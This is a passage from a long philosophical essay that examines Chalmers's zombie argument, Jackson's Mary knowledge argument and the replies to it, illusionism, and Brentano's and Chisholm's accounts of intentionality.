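The example of water supports this reply less than it first seems to. There is a possible world that would make "water is not H2O" true if it turned out to be ours. The physicalist needs a case in which there is no such world. Chalmers calls this a strong necessity, and he finds no clear examples elsewhere. In physics, he says, a connection that nobody can derive from anything more basic counts as a law of nature, and laws connect distinct things.

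Chalmers discusses God as a possible example of a strong necessity. Many theists believe that God exists necessarily but that nobody could prove it by reflection alone, so they must say that a world without God is conceivable but impossible. Chalmers rejects this kind of theism. A theist who wants to use the zombie argument has a problem, though, because its second premise seems to rule out a common conception of God. Chalmers offers a way round this. A necessary God would exist in every world with our physics but would not be physical. If all strong necessities connect two quite distinct things in this way, then one between brains and experiences would not make experiences physical either.

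Physicalists have tried to explain why experience should be exceptional. Christopher Hill suggests that we use one mental faculty to think about brains and another to think about experiences, so we can always conceive of one without the other. Chalmers objects that we also use different faculties to think about colour and shape, which explains why we can conceive of red squares, yet nobody concludes that red squares are impossible.

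Brian Loar compares concepts of experience to the ability to recognise "that sort of cactus" without knowing any botany. A walker and a botanist can have the same species in mind without realising it. Chalmers replies that the walker can fail to know which species it is because he recognises the cactus by its look, which some other plant might have shared. Loar holds that we recognise pain directly, not by some further feature, so this explanation does not apply to pain. Loar, however, asks why two concepts must stand for two properties when the world, not our concepts, determines what properties there are.

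Chalmers is right that strong necessities look suspicious if the only reason to believe in them is to save physicalism. But the causal argument is a reason to accept physicalism that is independent of zombies. He concedes that such reasons "count for something", though he also wants an independent account of this kind of necessity. Anyone who finds causal closure very well supported may reasonably accept physicalism even if it requires a strange necessity.

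### Duplicates that are conscious without anything extra

Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, turns Chalmers's method against him. An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of you in a world that contains nothing non-physical, and it has exactly your experiences. His argument runs:

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If they are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, consciousness is physical.
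4. So consciousness is physical.

The third premise can move from a mere possibility to the way things are because, in the anti-zombie world, the physical facts are enough for experience without any extra law. Our world has the same physical facts, so they must be enough here too. Zombies and anti-zombies therefore cannot both be possible. If both are conceivable, conceivability is not a reliable guide to possibility.

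Chalmers had already considered a related argument that starts from the conceivability of physicalism itself. He answered that physicalism may be conceivable at first sight but is not obviously conceivable in any stronger sense, since many people find it very hard to imagine that an experience is a physical process. He added that if zombies are conceivable and his principle is a priori, then ideal reflection rules out physicalism. He also noted that the earlier argument asks people to conceive of what is necessary, and so of all possible worlds at once.

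Frankish avoids this last point, because conceiving of an anti-zombie only requires imagining a creature whose pain is one of its brain states. He thinks difficulty in imagining something doesn't matter. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but reflection alone cannot exclude either. A physicalist can also reverse Chalmers's other answer by starting from anti-zombies and concluding that ideal reflection rules zombies out. Frankish adds that a separate proof that anti-zombies make no sense would probably refute physicalism by itself, so dualists would no longer need the zombie argument.

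Some who use this strategy reject the step from conceivability to possibility. Richard Brown, who calls his physical but conscious creatures "shombies", is willing to grant the step in *The Conceivability of Shombies* but still finds the zombie argument inconclusive.

Chalmers argues from the nature of physical description that no truth about experience follows from physics. This gives him a reason beyond intuition to think zombies conceivable, while Frankish mostly relies on the absence of any visible contradiction in anti-zombies. But Chalmers's argument does not show that anti-zombies are incoherent unless one already accepts that conceivable things are possible, which Frankish's example puts in doubt. The zombie argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who began as a physicalist.

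### The cost of dualism

Suppose the argument succeeds, Russellian monism is false, and closure holds. Physical causes are then enough for everything your body does, and your experiences seem to cause none of it. The pain of a burn would not make you pull your hand away or say "that hurts." Your zombie twin says the same words from the same physical causes, and Chalmers's zombie twin writes the same books.

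Chalmers regards epiphenomenalism as coherent though inelegant. He points out that people see certain experiences followed by certain actions, and would infer that the experiences cause the actions whether or not they did. Natural selection is not a serious difficulty for the view, because evolution could select for brains of a certain kind while basic laws ensured that such brains had experiences.

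It is harder to explain how people could know about experiences that never affect them. Kirk objects that attending to an experience, remembering it and comparing it with another all involve one change causing another. If experiences cause nothing, the body would have to do all of this without them, and he argues that people would then have no contact with their own experiences. Chalmers replies that an experience doesn't need to cause a belief about it, because it is part of that belief. A zombie has no experience of red, so it cannot share your belief that you are seeing red, even though it says the same words.

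This may explain how you know that you are in pain, but it does not explain why your words fit what you feel. If the laws connecting brains with experiences are independent of the laws of physics, there are possible worlds in which people scream and say "that hurts" while feeling pleasure. Chalmers admits that epiphenomenalists seem to need a lucky coincidence to explain the fit, and this seems to me the most serious problem with their view.

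A dualist can avoid this problem by denying closure. Chalmers thinks that quantum mechanics leaves more room for this than philosophers usually assume. In the standard version of the theory, a particle can be in a combination of several positions until someone measures it, when it takes on just one. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, so conscious observation might produce the change. However, other versions of quantum mechanics give measurement no special role, and the physiological evidence for closure still counts against a nonphysical mind that moves the body. Chalmers gives some credence to interactionism, epiphenomenalism and Russellian monism, and finds Russellian monism the most appealing in some ways.

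### Dualism without God

None of these options includes a God or an immaterial soul. Chalmers called his position "naturalistic dualism" in a 1995 passage that Closer to Truth quotes. On this view, physical theory stays as it is, and scientists add basic laws linking physical processes to experiences. Chalmers compares this to how nineteenth-century physicists accepted electromagnetism as basic instead of reducing it to what they already knew. He told Robert Lawrence Kuhn, in an interview that Mind Matters published in *Philosopher*, that adding consciousness to the list of basic properties need not lead to ghosts, spirits, demons or God.

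The pseudonymous blogger exapologist (2013) thinks that the mere possibility of a view like this undercuts classical theism. This goes too far, because theists may have reasons for their belief that don't involve consciousness. But the possibility is a fair objection to anyone who infers that God exists from the falsity of physicalism alone. A theist would do better to appeal to the fit between pain and injury, which Russellian monists and interactionists can explain by pain's effects but epiphenomenalists cannot.

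## Mary and colour: whether physics leaves out a fact

The zombie argument depends on what is possible. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, Chalmers's co-author on the example of water, had earlier argued against physicalism by asking what a person could learn from science. He published this knowledge argument in 1982 and restated it in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986).

Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and a black-and-white television. In this way she has come to know everything in a completed physics, chemistry and neuroscience, including what causes each brain state and what it causes in turn. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. It seems that she now learns what it is like to see red. Jackson's argument has two premises:

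1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. She does not know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them on her release.
3. So there are truths about people that the physicalist account leaves out.

Jackson makes the argument about other people's experiences because Mary's own experience of red did not exist while she was in the room, so a physicalist can agree that she knew nothing about it. But other people had been seeing red all along, and she now realises that their experiences had a feature she had missed. She could not have discovered this feature by thinking harder about what she already knew. Jackson claims only that she did not know what seeing red was like, not that she was unable to imagine it.

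Dennett rejects the second premise. He thinks someone who knew all the physical facts would recognise colours at first sight, so nobody could fool her with a blue banana. Even if he is right about the banana, Mary might work out from her other knowledge that it is blue. In that case, she would still be learning how blue looks.

Paul Churchland objected that the argument proves too much, because it seems to refute dualism as well. If a dualist lectured Mary over her television about non-physical experiences and their laws, she would still learn something when she saw the tomato. Jackson replies that black-and-white lessons could plausibly teach her all of physics, but dualists need not say they could teach her everything about experience. A theist can give the same answer, since a lecture on why God created colour vision would not tell Mary how red looks either. So if the argument works, it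 counts against strict naturalism but does not favour theism over liberal naturalism.

Some physicalists use a similar answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Owen Flanagan distinguishes the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the language of physical science can express everything. Mary's case may refute only the second claim. A fact about how red looks might consist wholly of physical facts and still be missing from her books. Strict naturalism allows for such facts. Its defenders would still have to explain why a complete physical description is enough to teach Mary about lakes and livers but not about seeing red.

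### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson originally combined the argument with epiphenomenalism, but he gave up both in the late 1990s. *Postscript on Qualia* explains his reason, which concerns the source of Mary's new knowledge. Seeing red leaves a memory trace that sustains her knowledge of what red is like when she is no longer looking at anything red. A false memory trace would sustain it just as well. The whole process has a physical explanation, and Jackson thinks people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of those opinions' causes requires. So Mary should not conclude that she has learned about anything non-physical.

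In 1982 Jackson argued that behaviour can be evidence of experiences that do not cause it. He compared this to the way a report in one newspaper can be good evidence that another newspaper carries a similar report, although neither report caused the other. He later decided that the comparison doesn't help. Readers can make the inference only because they know that the same event usually causes both reports, and they know this because of how newspaper reports have affected them in the past. No one could have learned of a similar link between experiences and behaviour if experiences affect nothing.

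Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, points out that the knowledge argument leads to epiphenomenalism only if one also accepts causal closure, which he sees no obligation to do. A dualist who rejects closure can say that the experience itself helped to produce Mary's memory of it. Robinson is right about the logic, so Jackson's change of mind should persuade people only as far as the evidence for closure does. If the knowledge argument fails, one of its premises must be false or must mean something other than it seems to, and physicalists disagree about which.

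### An ability instead of a fact

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that Mary gains an ability but no new information. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, uses the example of tasting Vegemite, a yeast spread. He admits that no amount of physics or physiology would teach you what Vegemite tastes like, and that materialism would be defeated if tasting it gave you a special kind of information that science leaves out. But he thinks that knowing what it tastes like consists in abilities that people don't expect lessons to give them: recognising the taste, imagining it, and using imagination to predict what you would do, such as whether you would accept a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

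Lewis compares people to a machine with two parts that work separately, like a clock radio. One part stores information and reasons with it. The other makes a template of any pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine could store a full description of a pattern and still be unable to recognise it, because it cannot turn descriptions into templates. When it encounters the pattern, it gains a template but no new information.

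Being able to imagine an experience does not seem to be enough for knowing what it is like. Earl Conee describes Martha, who has never seen cherry red but is very good at visualising shades that lie between shades she has seen. Once she learns that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, she can imagine it, but she doesn't know what it looks like until she actually imagines it. The ability doesn't seem necessary either. Someone who cannot imagine colours would still know what seeing green is like while staring at something green.

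Loar raised a more general difficulty. Mary can use what she learns in an inference. She might think, "If seeing red is like this for other people, then they have more reason to like sunsets than I supposed." She can think this without believing the first half, but the first half must be something that could be true or false, or nothing would follow from it. An ability is neither true nor false. Lewis could say that "like this" merely refers to whatever state Mary is in, but then she is using the phrase to think about that state, so she has gained more than the abilities on his list.

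Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on the story makes the same problem easier to see. Marianna leaves her black-and-white room for a second room, which contains coloured chairs and abstract paintings but nothing whose colour she knows from her reading. She looks at a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide and wonders which of them resembles the sky. She can now recognise, remember and imagine all four colours, but if she guesses the red one, she has a false belief about how the sky looks to other people, which she couldn't even have formed in the first room. So she first gains a new way of thinking from seeing colours, and can then use it to form true or false beliefs.

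### An old fact under a new concept

Many physicalists therefore accept that Mary gains knowledge but deny that she discovers a new fact. Someone can know that Hesperus, the evening star, is a planet without knowing that Phosphorus, the morning star, is one, although both names refer to Venus. In the same way, Mary already knew about a certain brain property under a scientific concept. When she sees the tomato, she comes to think of the same property under a phenomenal concept, the kind people use for their own experiences.

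The comparison with Venus has a weak point. People who think of Venus in two ways do so through two of its properties, being visible in the evening and being visible in the morning. If Mary now thinks of a brain state through how it feels, and the feel is a further property, then the physicalist has to account for that property too. To avoid this, the physicalist must hold that phenomenal concepts somehow pick out a brain state directly.

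Loar's recognitional concepts, which he likened to a walker's concept of a cactus, are meant to do this. On his account, the blueness of an experience is a physical property that triggers the concept, and the concept refers to that same property. The concept doesn't describe the property in terms of neurons, so nobody could work out by reflection that it refers to the same thing as a term in a neuroscience textbook. Critics such as Levine doubt that triggering is enough. Temperature triggers a thermostat's states, but we aren't tempted to say that temperature is present to the thermostat in the way that a colour is present to someone thinking about how it looks.

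Papineau once proposed that a phenomenal concept includes an experience, much as a sentence about a word can include that word in quotation marks. On this view, the concept has the form "that state: ___", with an actual experience filling the blank. When Mary sees the tomato, her brain enters a certain state, and she can think about that state by using it as part of her thought. Later she can fill the blank by imagining red, which produces a similar state. While she was in the room she had nothing to fill it with, so she could not form the concept however much she read. Her scientific concept refers to the same brain state but doesn't contain it. The proposal might also explain why physical descriptions seem to leave the feeling out, since thinking about a pain in the phenomenal way involves something like a pain, whereas thinking about nerve fibres does not. Papineau has since abandoned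 it and now treats phenomenal concepts as a special case of the concepts people use in perception, but Katalin Balog still defends a version of it.

### Chalmers's dilemma

In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) argues that no account of this kind can help physicalism. Each account relies on some special psychological feature of human beings, such as the capacity for quotational concepts. This feature must explain what people know about their experiences, including what Mary learns, and physics must be able to explain the feature. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves that lack it.

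1. If we can conceive of them, then physical facts do not explain why we have the feature.
2. If we cannot, then the zombies we conceive of have the feature too.
3. But zombies do not know what we know about experience, so in that case the feature does not explain our knowledge.
4. So either physics cannot explain the feature, or the feature cannot explain our knowledge.

The argument requires only that zombies be conceivable, not that they be possible, and most physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts already grant that they are conceivable. The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Chalmers supports by imagining Mary's zombie twin leaving her own black-and-white room. The twin becomes able to sort red things from green ones, and she may also learn something she could express as "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see the tomato, so she does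 not make Mary's discovery.

Papineau's proposal illustrates the dilemma. If only a conscious experience can fill the blank in "that state: —", then zombies lack such concepts, and we must explain experience before we can explain how humans come to have them. If a brain state can fill the blank whether or not it feels like anything, then zombies have the concepts too. They would still not know what red is like, so having the concepts cannot explain Mary's knowledge.

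Balog denies the third step. She holds that a zombie who says "I am phenomenally conscious" says something true, because the phrase refers to a brain state when a zombie uses it. Chalmers replies by imagining two zombies, one who denies that phenomenal consciousness exists and one who insists that it does. He thinks the first is surely right, but Balog's view implies that the second is. Balog also describes possible "Yogis", people who can directly recognise some of their own brain states even though those states feel like nothing. Chalmers thinks a Yogi in a new brain state would learn only that this sort of state is this sort of state, which is far less than Mary learns.

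Physicalists could also answer that they need to explain less than Chalmers demands, perhaps only why nobody can infer truths about experience from physics. Zombies could not make that inference either, as Chalmers agrees, because their concepts would be just as separate as ours. This would support Papineau's view that the sense of a gap is no evidence for dualism. Chalmers replies that the case for dualism starts from what Mary knows, not from what anyone says about it. That describes his argument fairly, but it means the argument cannot persuade a physicalist who thinks Mary's knowledge is itself a physical state.

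Physicalists can also accept that phenomenal concepts raise an explanatory gap of their own. They can say that having such a concept is identical to being in a certain physical state, and that identities need no explanation. Chalmers regards this as the most reasonable reply. He rightly adds that phenomenal concepts then give no reason to be a physicalist, because the reply already assumes that explanatory gaps are no threat to physicalism. Support for physicalism would have to come from elsewhere, most likely the causal argument, and an account of phenomenal concepts would only describe how a physical mind might think about itself.

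### Mary and the evening star

In *Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?*, Sassarini (2025) defends the comparison with Venus and argues that nothing about Mary's case is peculiar to consciousness. A Frege puzzle, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, is a case where someone seems to know a thing under one name but not under another. Sassarini divides Mary's progress into stages, much as Nida-Rümelin does. In the room, Mary calls the physical property that makes up the look of red "ph-red". When she first sees something red, she does not know which colour it is and calls its look "wow". Later, somebody tells her that wow is ph-red.

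Sassarini argues that whether Mary then learns something new depends on how sentences about knowledge work in general. According to followers of Frege, "wow is ph-red" and "ph-red is ph-red" describe the same fact but express different propositions, so she learns a new proposition. Others hold that the two sentences express the same proposition, but that we can truly say Mary knows it under the name "wow" only once she has thought of it that way. A third group holds that she already knew the proposition and only lacked a way of putting it. Philosophers give the same three answers about a person who discovers that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and nobody thinks any of these answers requires Venus to have a non-physical property.

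An opponent will say that the person who learns about Venus also learns that the brightest planet in the evening is the brightest planet in the morning, which is substantial and could have been false. Mary seems to learn nothing comparable if the look of red could not have been anything but ph-red. Sassarini replies that Mary does learn something that could have been false, such as that the colour people call "red" has the look of the thing she was shown, since somebody might have shown her a green thing instead. Some ordinary Frege puzzles also involve very little information. For example, you might see two ends of a distant object, take them for two objects, and then realise that "that is that".

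Many readers still feel that Mary's discovery is much richer than this reply allows. Sassarini argues that if "richer" means that Mary could rationally have believed one thing and doubted the other, then a new way of thinking explains it. If it means that Mary discovers a new kind of fact, then asking physicalists to explain it is asking them to explain why physicalism is false. Sassarini also suggests that Mary's new way of thinking involves acquaintance, a direct contact with the look of red that does not depend on describing it.

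The first part of this answer works against anyone who simply insists that Mary's knowledge is substantial, but the appeal to acquaintance is less secure. Chalmers uses acquaintance as his example of a feature that nobody would predict from the structure of the brain, so appealing to it brings back the first half of his dilemma. Sassarini does not commit to any particular theory of acquaintance, and a physicalist would need one on which zombies must have acquaintance too.

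After becoming a physicalist, Jackson still held that if physical facts guarantee facts about experience, it must be possible in principle to work out the second from the first. In *Mind and Illusion*, he draws on the history of heat. Physicists found that the motion of molecules explains everything that gases do. They concluded that temperature in a gas is the average energy of its molecules, when they could have concluded that gases have no temperature. Jackson thinks they were justified only because the concept of temperature already included the idea that temperature is whatever plays a certain role. Papineau may be right that an identity needs no explanation, but it does need a justification. Without a conceptual link of this kind, physicalists would have no more reason to identify seeing red with a brain process than to say that nobody sees red. Most people will answer that they know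 they have experiences, but illusionists think this is what should be in doubt.

### Whether phenomenal character is an illusion

Jackson himself came to accept part of this view. He came to think that an experience of red represents things as being a certain way, and that its redness belongs to what it represents. People who believe in fairies represent the world as containing fairies, but their brains contain none. Likewise, an experience can represent a tomato as having a simple, non-physical quality that nothing has.

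Jackson also explains why colour seems non-physical. Complicated information usually takes time to gather. In his example, a visitor has to collect many facts and put them together to find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the season, whereas one look is enough to see that something is round. Colour vision is unusual because it delivers complicated information about surfaces as fast as it delivers shapes. So colour looks like a simple property, and since no simple physical property fits, it looks non-physical. When Mary leaves the room, she enters a new kind of representational state and becomes able to recognise, remember and imagine that state. Jackson thus comes to agree with Lewis and Nemirow, though he thinks nobody could have known they were right without this theory of experience.

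He accepts that seeing red feels like something. He thinks a state has a feel if it represents enough detail, does so immediately, and plays the right part in changing what a person believes. The details must also be inseparable. You can describe a ball's shape in a sentence without mentioning its colour, but you cannot see the shape without seeing some colour, counting black, white and grey. Someone like Levine can still ask why a state with all these features should feel like anything.

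Strong illusionists such as Dennett, Keith Frankish and François Kammerer answer that it doesn't, in Levine's sense. *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish 2024) defines illusionism as the denial of the phenomenal properties that philosophers have traditionally thought make experience conscious. On this view, people do have pains, which make them wince and complain. When they attend to a pain, they detect real physical properties of their brains, but introspection misrepresents these as an indescribable inner quality. If this is right, Mary's discovery is partly a mistake, because she comes to believe in a quality that nothing has. Illusionists avoid Chalmers's dilemma because they deny that there is any knowledge of phenomenal character to explain. They have to explain only why people believe in phenomenal character, and a zombie would have the same belief.

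In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to critics, Frankish endorses Dennett's view that illusionism should be the default theory. When a magician seems to saw someone in half, sensible people look for the trick before they revise biology. Frankish and Dennett want philosophers to look just as thoroughly for an ordinary illusion before they add anything to physics.

The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain would hurt, much as Kripke held that whatever feels like pain is pain. On this view, seeming to be in pain is itself an experience with the phenomenal character that illusionists deny. In *The Realist Dilemma* (2024), Beghetto calls the assumption behind this objection "No-Gap", meaning that there is no difference between appearance and reality for phenomenal properties. She argues that illusionists can consistently reject it. They can treat the seeming as a judgement,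 or as some other brain state that represents an inner quality. A state can represent a quality without having it, just as the written word "loud" makes no sound. Anyone who insists that the seeming must be an experience in the disputed sense is assuming that illusionism is false.

So illusionism is consistent, but it is still very hard to believe. A person can easily believe that two lines are the same length while they go on looking different. It is much harder to imagine clearly a toothache that lacks the quality it seems to have. Illusionists have to explain why reflection does not correct our belief in this case, as it does with other illusions. Until they can, it seems more reasonable to accept that the toothache has this quality than to deny it because of a general preference for ordinary explanations. Someone who finds the causal argument compelling and every other physicalist reply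 inadequate may disagree.

Philosophers also dispute what illusionists are denying. If "phenomenal consciousness" means something private, indescribable and non-physical, a physicalist can easily deny that it exists, but many who believe in it will say they never meant that. If it means only what pains and tastes have in common, the denial looks absurd. Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, recommends that illusionists use the second definition. He argues that the concept it yields looks innocent but carries problematic commitments. Similarly, villagers might explain "witch" by pointing at certain women, without mentioning magic, and still mean someone with magical powers. If none of the women has such powers, there are no witches, although the women exist. Kammerer also thinks illusionists should not redefine "phenomenal consciousness" merely so they can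 keep saying it exists.

This argument depends on what people have in mind when they talk about phenomenal consciousness, and one could ask non-philosophers as well as philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) in which 82 percent of respondents answered that Mary, while still in her room, would not know what it is like to see red. The result held across a range of demographic groups, so the intuition probably does not come from studying philosophy. The result doesn't show which reply to Jackson is correct, because Lewis, Loar and Papineau could all have given the majority answer, and illusionists expect most people to give it. To get evidence about Kammerer's claim, researchers would have to ask a different question, such as whether a toothache would still be what people had taken it to be if it turned out to be only activity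 in nerve cells.

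## Diogenes and the honest man: Brentano and Chisholm on intentionality

Thoughts pose a different problem for strict naturalism from pains and colours, because people can think about things that do not exist. According to legend, the Greek philosopher Diogenes carried a lamp through Athens in daylight, looking for an honest man. In *Perceiving* (1957), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm points out that Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there had been none. But he could not have sat in his tub unless there had been a tub. Similarly, a horse can want a meal that never comes, but it can eat only oats that are there.

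"Diogenes sits in a tub" can be true only if both Diogenes and the tub exist. "Diogenes looks for an honest man" has the same grammar, but only Diogenes has to exist for it to be true. A brain can be physically related to the things around it, but it is hard to see how it could be physically related to a man who never existed.

### What Brentano meant

Chisholm presented his argument as a defence of Franz Brentano, whose *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* appeared in 1874. Brentano wrote there that every mental phenomenon includes an object within itself. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love or desire, there is something we love or desire. He thought nothing physical was like this. He called the feature "intentional inexistence", a term he took from medieval philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that the Latin root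 of "intentional" suggests a mind aimed at its object like a bow at a target, so the word should not be confused with "intention" in the sense of a plan to act.

"Inexistence" can suggest that the object does not exist, or that it exists *in* the mind. Moran (1996), in *Brentano's Thesis*, argues that Brentano meant the second, since medieval writers used the Latin *inesse* for the way a property exists in a thing. Chisholm came to read the 1874 passage as giving the unicorn that someone thinks about a kind of being "short of actuality but more than nothingness" (quoted in Moran 2013, *Intentionality*). Brentano rejected any such view in a letter of 1905, writing that someone who thinks of a horse is thinking of a horse and not of a "thought-of horse". Moran suspects that the early Brentano did put something between the mind and the world, but Fréchette, in *Brentano's Thesis (Revisited)*,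 accepts what Brentano says in the letter.

Brentano's student Alexius Meinong accepted that there are objects that do not exist, including golden mountains and round squares. A naturalist would find these at least as hard to fit into the natural world as thoughts. Brentano disagreed with Meinong. In 1911 he wrote that thinking merely resembles a relation and might better be called "quasi-relational". Kriegel, in *The Epistemology of Intentionality*, explains Brentano's reason with the example of Bigfoot. If we say that Bigfoot is bigger than a gorilla, we mean that he would be bigger if he existed. But if we say that Jane is thinking of Bigfoot, we do not mean that she would be thinking of him if he existed. We are describing Jane by saying what kind of thinker she is at that moment.

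This view needs no strange objects, but Jerry Fodor objected to theories of this type. He argued that if seeing a unicorn and seeing a dragon were just two different states of a person, the word "seeing" would have no more to do with what they share than "dog" has to do with "dogmatic". The view also doesn't explain what makes Jane's state a thought of Bigfoot and not of the yeti.

Moran shows that Brentano did not argue in 1874 that intentionality makes the mental irreducible to the physical and so refutes materialism, though philosophers often credit him with this claim. Brentano wanted to mark out the subject matter of psychology, and by "physical phenomena" he meant appearances such as colours and sounds, not brains. He thought that mental life depends on the body but that physiology does not explain it, a view that resembles Levine's early view of pain. He later became a dualist, but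 it was Chisholm who turned the 1874 passage into an argument against reduction and replaced Brentano's descriptions of mental life with tests on sentences. Niel, in *From Mental Phenomena to Propositional Attitudes*, regards this as a break with Brentano, despite Chisholm's constant references to him.

### Chisholm's marks of an intentional sentence

Chisholm calls a simple sentence intentional if it has at least one of three marks:

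1. It contains a name or description that may or may not apply to anything. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" does not imply that there are honest men or that there are none, and neither does its denial.
2. It contains a clause that may be true or false. "James believes there are tigers in India" leaves open whether there are any, and so does its denial.
3. Replacing a name or description with another for the same thing can turn it from true to false. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. He was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

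The second mark mentions denials to exclude some sentences that have nothing to do with minds. "He is able to visit India" does not imply that he will go, but it lacks the second mark because its denial, "He is not able to visit India", implies that he won't. Chisholm needs the third mark for knowing and perceiving, since nobody can know what is false or see what is not there. Philosophers call sentences with the third mark intensional, spelled with an *s*.

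Chisholm then restates Brentano's thesis in two parts:

1. We can describe everything that is not psychological without using intentional sentences.
2. To describe believing, wanting, perceiving and the like, we must use either intentional sentences or terms that we do not need for anything else.

The first part allows for loose talk. People say a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12, but they could say instead that pressing certain keys makes it print a slip marked "12". The second part deals with the trick of replacing "a man takes something to be a deer" with "his perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". The new sentence has none of the marks of intentionality, but nobody needs the phrase "deer-inclusive" to describe rocks or rivers, and until someone explains the phrase in other terms, it only hides the problem.

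Needing a special vocabulary for something does not show that it is non-physical. Biologists need the word "photosynthesis" only for living things, but they can say what it is in chemical terms. So Chisholm's case depends on whether anyone can say what belief is in physical terms.

### Three attempts to define belief in other terms

A. J. Ayer had suggested that a man is thinking of a unicorn if, among other things, he is disposed to use symbols that designate unicorns. But "The German word *Einhorn* designates unicorns" is itself an intentional sentence, because neither it nor its denial implies that there are unicorns. And a noise designates something only because people use it to designate that thing. Ayer's proposal therefore needs a definition of "designates" that avoids intentional sentences.

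Rudolf Carnap proposed that what a word means for a speaker is the condition that an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Chisholm tests this definition with the example of Karl, a German speaker who mistakes a fox for a dog. If someone asks him "Hund?", he will say yes. The fox therefore meets the condition for Karl to apply "Hund", so the definition implies that his word is true of the fox, even though he is mistaken.

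Perhaps the condition should be the one that objects meet *more often than not* when Karl applies the word. This helps with "Hund" if Karl is usually right about dogs. But suppose this is the only fox he has ever met. Since he did not call it "Fuchs", the definition implies that "Fuchs" is not true of it. Or suppose Karl believes in unicorns, and the one time he thinks he sees one, it is a horse. Then, by this definition, the horse counts as an "Einhorn".

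"Hund" is true of whatever meets the condition that Karl *believes* a thing meets when he calls it "Hund". But this explains meaning in terms of belief, so we cannot then explain belief in terms of meaning. Carnap later conceded that a definition of "designates" should use "believes".

A second group of theories starts from signs. A bell can signify food to a dog, and psychologists had suggested that this is because the bell affects the dog as food would have. Chisholm asks how similar the effects have to be. If the effects need only have something in common, every stimulus signifies every other, because all stimuli cause some activity in the nerves. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it signifies food only if the dog eats the bell. If it must have effects that only food can have, then nothing but food can signify food.

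Hans Reichenbach's account of perceptual belief has a similar difficulty. He held that a person takes something to be a dog if they are in a bodily state that always occurs when a dog stimulates their senses. Being alive is such a state, so every living person would be taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach replied that the person needs *all* the neural properties that they must have whenever a dog stimulates their senses. This version allows Karl to mistake a fox for a dog, but it implies that nobody can mistake a dog for a fox.

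Chisholm thought a third approach, which starts from expectation, offered the best hope of refuting Brentano. On this approach, to expect something is to be in a bodily state that the event would fulfil or its absence would disrupt. The bell, for example, may put the dog in a state that food would reinforce and a lack of food would upset. Chisholm allowed that this might work for animals and infants.

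But suppose that Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. According to the definition, meeting her there would fulfil his bodily state, or failing to meet her would disrupt it. Yet Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else, or meet a stranger and take her for his aunt. So the definition has to add that he *takes* the person he meets to be his aunt. He might also go to the railway station believing that it is the bus terminal, in which case finding her there could surprise him, so the definition must also mention where he believes he is. If he is in a hurry and not concerned about her, he may feel nothing whether he meets her or not. The definition could add that he is looking for her, but he may still have more pressing desires. Every repair reintroduces a term of the kind the definition was meant to replace.

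R. B. Braithwaite's definition of belief has the same problem. He proposed that to believe something is to be ready to act in ways that will satisfy one's desires if the belief is true. Chisholm imagines people who want to survive a trip over Niagara Falls and rightly believe that the water at the bottom is deep. They go over and die. Their belief was true but their action did not satisfy their desire, so the definition wrongly implies that they never had the belief.

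Jones's case suggests a reason for these failures. What people do depends on many of their beliefs and desires together, so no single belief has a characteristic kind of behaviour. Still, Chisholm claims only "some justification" for the thesis, and only until somebody carries out one of these programmes.

Chisholm also tests only definitions, and physicalists may not need any. We might discover empirically that a belief is a physical state, as we discovered that water is H2O, or beliefs might supervene on physical facts without being definable in terms of them. Chisholm's argument therefore does not refute strict naturalism. But it does show that a naturalist theory, whether it explains what a thought is about by the thought's causes or by its biological function, must allow Karl to think "dog" when the animal in front of him is a fox.

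### Testing the marks

Chisholm was not satisfied with his three marks for long. Ciecierski (2016), in *Linguistic Criteria of Intentionality*, quotes Jaegwon Kim's memories of Chisholm's seminars at Brown University in the early 1960s. Each time, Chisholm put a new definition of "intentional sentence" on the blackboard and challenged the students to refute it, which they usually could. He often repaired the definition on the spot, and when that failed he came back the following week with another.

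Some sentences have all three marks without being about minds. Ciecierski's example is "It is contingent that the fourth son of Socrates is born in Sparta", where "contingent" means neither necessary nor impossible. Neither this sentence nor its denial implies that Socrates had a fourth son, or that any son of his was born in Sparta. Sentences of this form also have the third mark, since it is contingent that the number of planets in the solar system is eight, but not contingent that eight is eight. Statements about laws of nature can have the third mark too.

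Chisholm's last criterion, which Ciecierski takes from Kim, deals with some of these cases. Putting "Diogenes believes that" in front of any sentence, even "2 + 2 = 5", produces a sentence that could have been true and could have been false. Phrases such as "it is necessary that" do not seem to do this, since many philosophers hold that whatever is necessary could not have failed to be necessary. But the criterion also excludes knowledge. Nobody can know a falsehood, so "John knows that 2 + 2 = 5" could not have been true.

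Other sentences are about minds but have none of the original marks. The French novelist Romain Gary also wrote under the name Ajar. Anyone who saw Gary saw an existing person and also saw Ajar, whether or not they knew he had two names. Verbs such as "watch" and "listen to" behave similarly. Chisholm could appeal to the second half of his thesis, since nobody needs the word "watch" to describe rocks. But then the marks would no longer separate the mental from everything else. Kriegel objects that even where the marks work, they are only symptoms, which can let us recognise something without knowing what it is.

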